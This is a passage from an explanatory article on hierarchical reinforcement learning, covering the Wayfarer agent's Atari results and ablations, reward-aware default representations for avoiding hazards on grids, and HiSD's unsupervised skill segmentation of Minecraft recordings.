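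| Game | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 40 | 0 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 160 | 180 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 435 | 0 | 1,619 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,055 | 1,934 | 5,829 | 1,935 |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 16,930 | 18,830 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,730 | −15,883 | −29,961 | −29,709 |
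| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −42 | −0.1 | −3 |

On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference, Wayfarer's mean over the ten games is 0.54. The published averages give about 0.48 for Rainbow, 0.49 for IQN and 0.58 for DreamerV3, so Wayfarer is slightly ahead of the first two and level with the third. Its median is much higher than theirs, at 0.69 compared with roughly 0.13 for Rainbow, 0.23 for IQN and 0.40 for DreamerV3. Much of the gap between Wayfarer's mean and median comes from *Skiing*, where it did far worse than random play. Without that game, its mean would be 0.71.

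The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the published runs of Rainbow and IQN used smaller action sets, didn't repeat actions at random and gave the agents information about when the player lost a life. Lintunen and Machado think these differences may favour the baselines.

No agent scored above zero in *Pitfall!*, an adventure game with treasure that is very hard to find. Wayfarer still learned competent options. After a fifth of the agent's training, one option crossed a deadly puddle, another jumped over holes and climbed out when it fell in, and a third travelled underground. The agent couldn't turn these skills into points, a limit of any method that rewards travel and leaves finding treasure to chance.

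After 6% of training in *Private Eye*, a single option had learned to reach a gun that takes about 600 correct joystick decisions to get to. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, two options learned when the agent had seen only the first room still used ropes and ladders sensibly in later rooms. Lintunen and Machado chose these examples and call the evidence anecdotal. For the *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye* examples, they also switched off the random stopping of options, so the agent itself never followed an option for that long without stopping.

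### How much of the score comes from the options

The controlled test removes only the options. After 100 million frames, with three runs per game, the full agent's median was 2.51 times that of the version without options. Its *interquartile mean*, which ignores the top and bottom quarters of runs, was 1.44 times as high, and its mean 1.21 times. These smaller ratios are a safer guide to the typical gain, because with ten games the median depends on the two in the middle. The improvement is still substantial, especially since the team retuned the exploration noise for the version without options.

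Another version kept the options but used them only for exploration, as Klissarov and Machado had done. It was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore and worse overall. It also explored by making random choices on a fixed schedule instead of adding noise to the main network. When Lintunen and Machado compared two versions that both used the fixed schedule, estimating the options' values helped only slightly. Exploration is therefore the best-supported benefit here, as it was when Nachum and colleagues tested hierarchies on the ant in 2019.

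### Options that follow the traffic

Methods in this family use smoothness as a proxy objective, which can be satisfied by things unrelated to the agent, such as a countdown timer or a car slowly crossing the screen. If an eigenfunction tracks the timer, one of its two options steadily gains reward and the other steadily loses it, whatever the agent does, so neither has anything to learn. Any behaviour can therefore be a degenerate skill in this family, including standing still, which was also one for DIAYN.

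Lintunen and Machado show this happening in *Freeway*. When they trained the representation on the images alone, its smoothest non-constant eigenfunction followed the two slowest cars. The chicken can only move up and down and cannot affect the traffic.

Their fix trains the representation network on a second task. Given two images from the same game, about ten steps apart on average, the network must predict which action the agent took just after the first. Changes in the chicken's height help with this prediction, while the cars' positions don't. Both tasks share the layers that process the image, so those layers learn to favour what the agent can affect. With this addition, the eigenfunction followed the chicken's height. The main network has its own image layers, so it can still use the cars' positions to choose when to cross.

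The repair improved the aggregate score over the ten games, but it only encourages the intended representation and doesn't guarantee it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the trained representation was still sensitive to parts of the on-screen display, as well as to keys, doors and skulls. Some of these do change in response to the player's actions. For example, a key disappears when the player takes it, so it is useful to track.

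### Options that walk through hazards

The Laplacian records which states connect, so it does not distinguish a dangerous route from a safe one. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on four grids where the agent lost 1 point for each step and 20 for stepping on a red tile. The shortest path to the goal crossed red tiles, and an agent guided by the smoothest eigenvector went straight through them.

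They started from the *successor representation*, a table that holds the same discounted visit counts as the successor measure in forward-backward methods. Its eigenvectors match the Laplacian's, and an agent can learn it step by step. Each entry adds up all the paths from one state to another, weighting each path by its probability and by γ raised to its length. Tse and colleagues replaced it with the *default representation*, in which the weight depends on the rewards along the path:

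weight of a path = probability of the path × exp(total reward ÷ λ).

They set λ to 1.3. For example, if a four-step path through one red tile loses 23 points and a ten-step detour loses 10, the exponential term weights the detour more heavily by a factor of exp(13/1.3), or about 22,000. A random walk with four possible moves at each step is 4,096 times less likely to follow the detour than the four-step path, so overall the detour still counts about five times as much. Under the successor representation, both the probability and the discount give more weight to the path through the red tile.

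Options built from the default representation avoided the red tiles better than ordinary eigenoptions, but visited slightly fewer states because going around the tiles takes longer. When Tse and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal, it learned much faster with the reward-aware options. If every step has the same negative reward, the default and successor representations have identical eigenvectors, so using the default representation makes no difference.

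The method still depends on the reward, because somebody has to attach a penalty to the red tiles. An agent that learns the representation from experience must also step on some of those tiles first. Tse and colleagues tested only environments small enough to list every state, and they warn that the exponentials can cause numerical errors over long journeys. Klissarov and colleagues report that in 2026 Tse and Machado proposed a way to estimate the main eigenvector with a neural network.

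Wayfarer's representation contains no reward information, but its options still avoided the skulls in rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* that the agent had never seen. This is likely because touching a skull kills the player and interrupts the journey, so the option loses its own reward. An option would have no incentive to avoid a hazard that lowers the score without blocking the way, such as a red tile. Wayfarer's main network could still learn from the score to avoid choosing options that cross such hazards.

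### What the designer still sets

Wayfarer needs no list of subgoals, x-y prior or chosen factors. These choices remain:

| Setting | Value | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Number of eigenfunctions | 6 | How many options there are (ten) |
| Chance of stopping at each step | 0.2 | How long options last (five steps on average) |
| Spacing of paired images | About 10 steps on average | Over what interval a change counts as slow |
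| Weight on guessing the action | 1.0 | How strongly the representation favours what the agent can affect |
| Steps per value update | 3 | How far credit moves at a time |

These are more abstract than the choices a robot engineer makes for a walking controller, and the same values served all ten games, but they still shape behaviour. For example, every option has the same chance of stopping, although Machado and colleagues had argued in 2017 that options should run for different lengths of time. The method also relies on the designer's belief that slow changes under the agent's control are worth causing. That works well for games in which progress means reaching new rooms. Travel helps less in *Beam Rider*, a shooting game in which Wayfarer scored less than a third of what Rainbow did.

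The results also come entirely from video games. A real robot could not practise for 200 million frames, and its mistakes would have worse consequences than losing a life in a game.

### Skills cut out of recordings

The structure can also come from recorded behaviour instead of the environment's layout. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, published a method in January 2026 that finds skills in recordings without any record of the actions. Their main test used 500 episodes of the block-building game Minecraft, played by OpenAI's VPT agent until it had collected two blocks of stone. The method, HiSD, works in two stages:

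1. It assigns every frame to one of a limited number of skills, by visual similarity. A penalty for switching between nearby frames keeps each skill running for a while.
2. It writes each episode as a string of skills and compresses the strings. Whenever a pair of neighbouring skills recurs, it replaces the pair with a new symbol. "Wood, table, stone, wood, table" becomes "X, stone, X", and X is now a higher-level skill. Repeating this builds a hierarchy.

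The designer sets the maximum number of skills. With 14 categories of behaviour, HiSD's segments overlapped by 38% on average with labels taken from the game's records, compared with 14% and 6% for two earlier methods that also received action labels and the correct order of subtasks. The compression step is less reliable, because it treats any small difference between two strings as real. All 500 Minecraft episodes had different hierarchies, although they shared the same objective.

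Turning the segments into options that an agent can run does require recorded actions. After Harvey and colleagues supplied these, an agent using the hierarchy learned to collect a log in half of its attempts. An agent whose skills were segmented using the game's own records succeeded every time, and one with only primitive actions failed.
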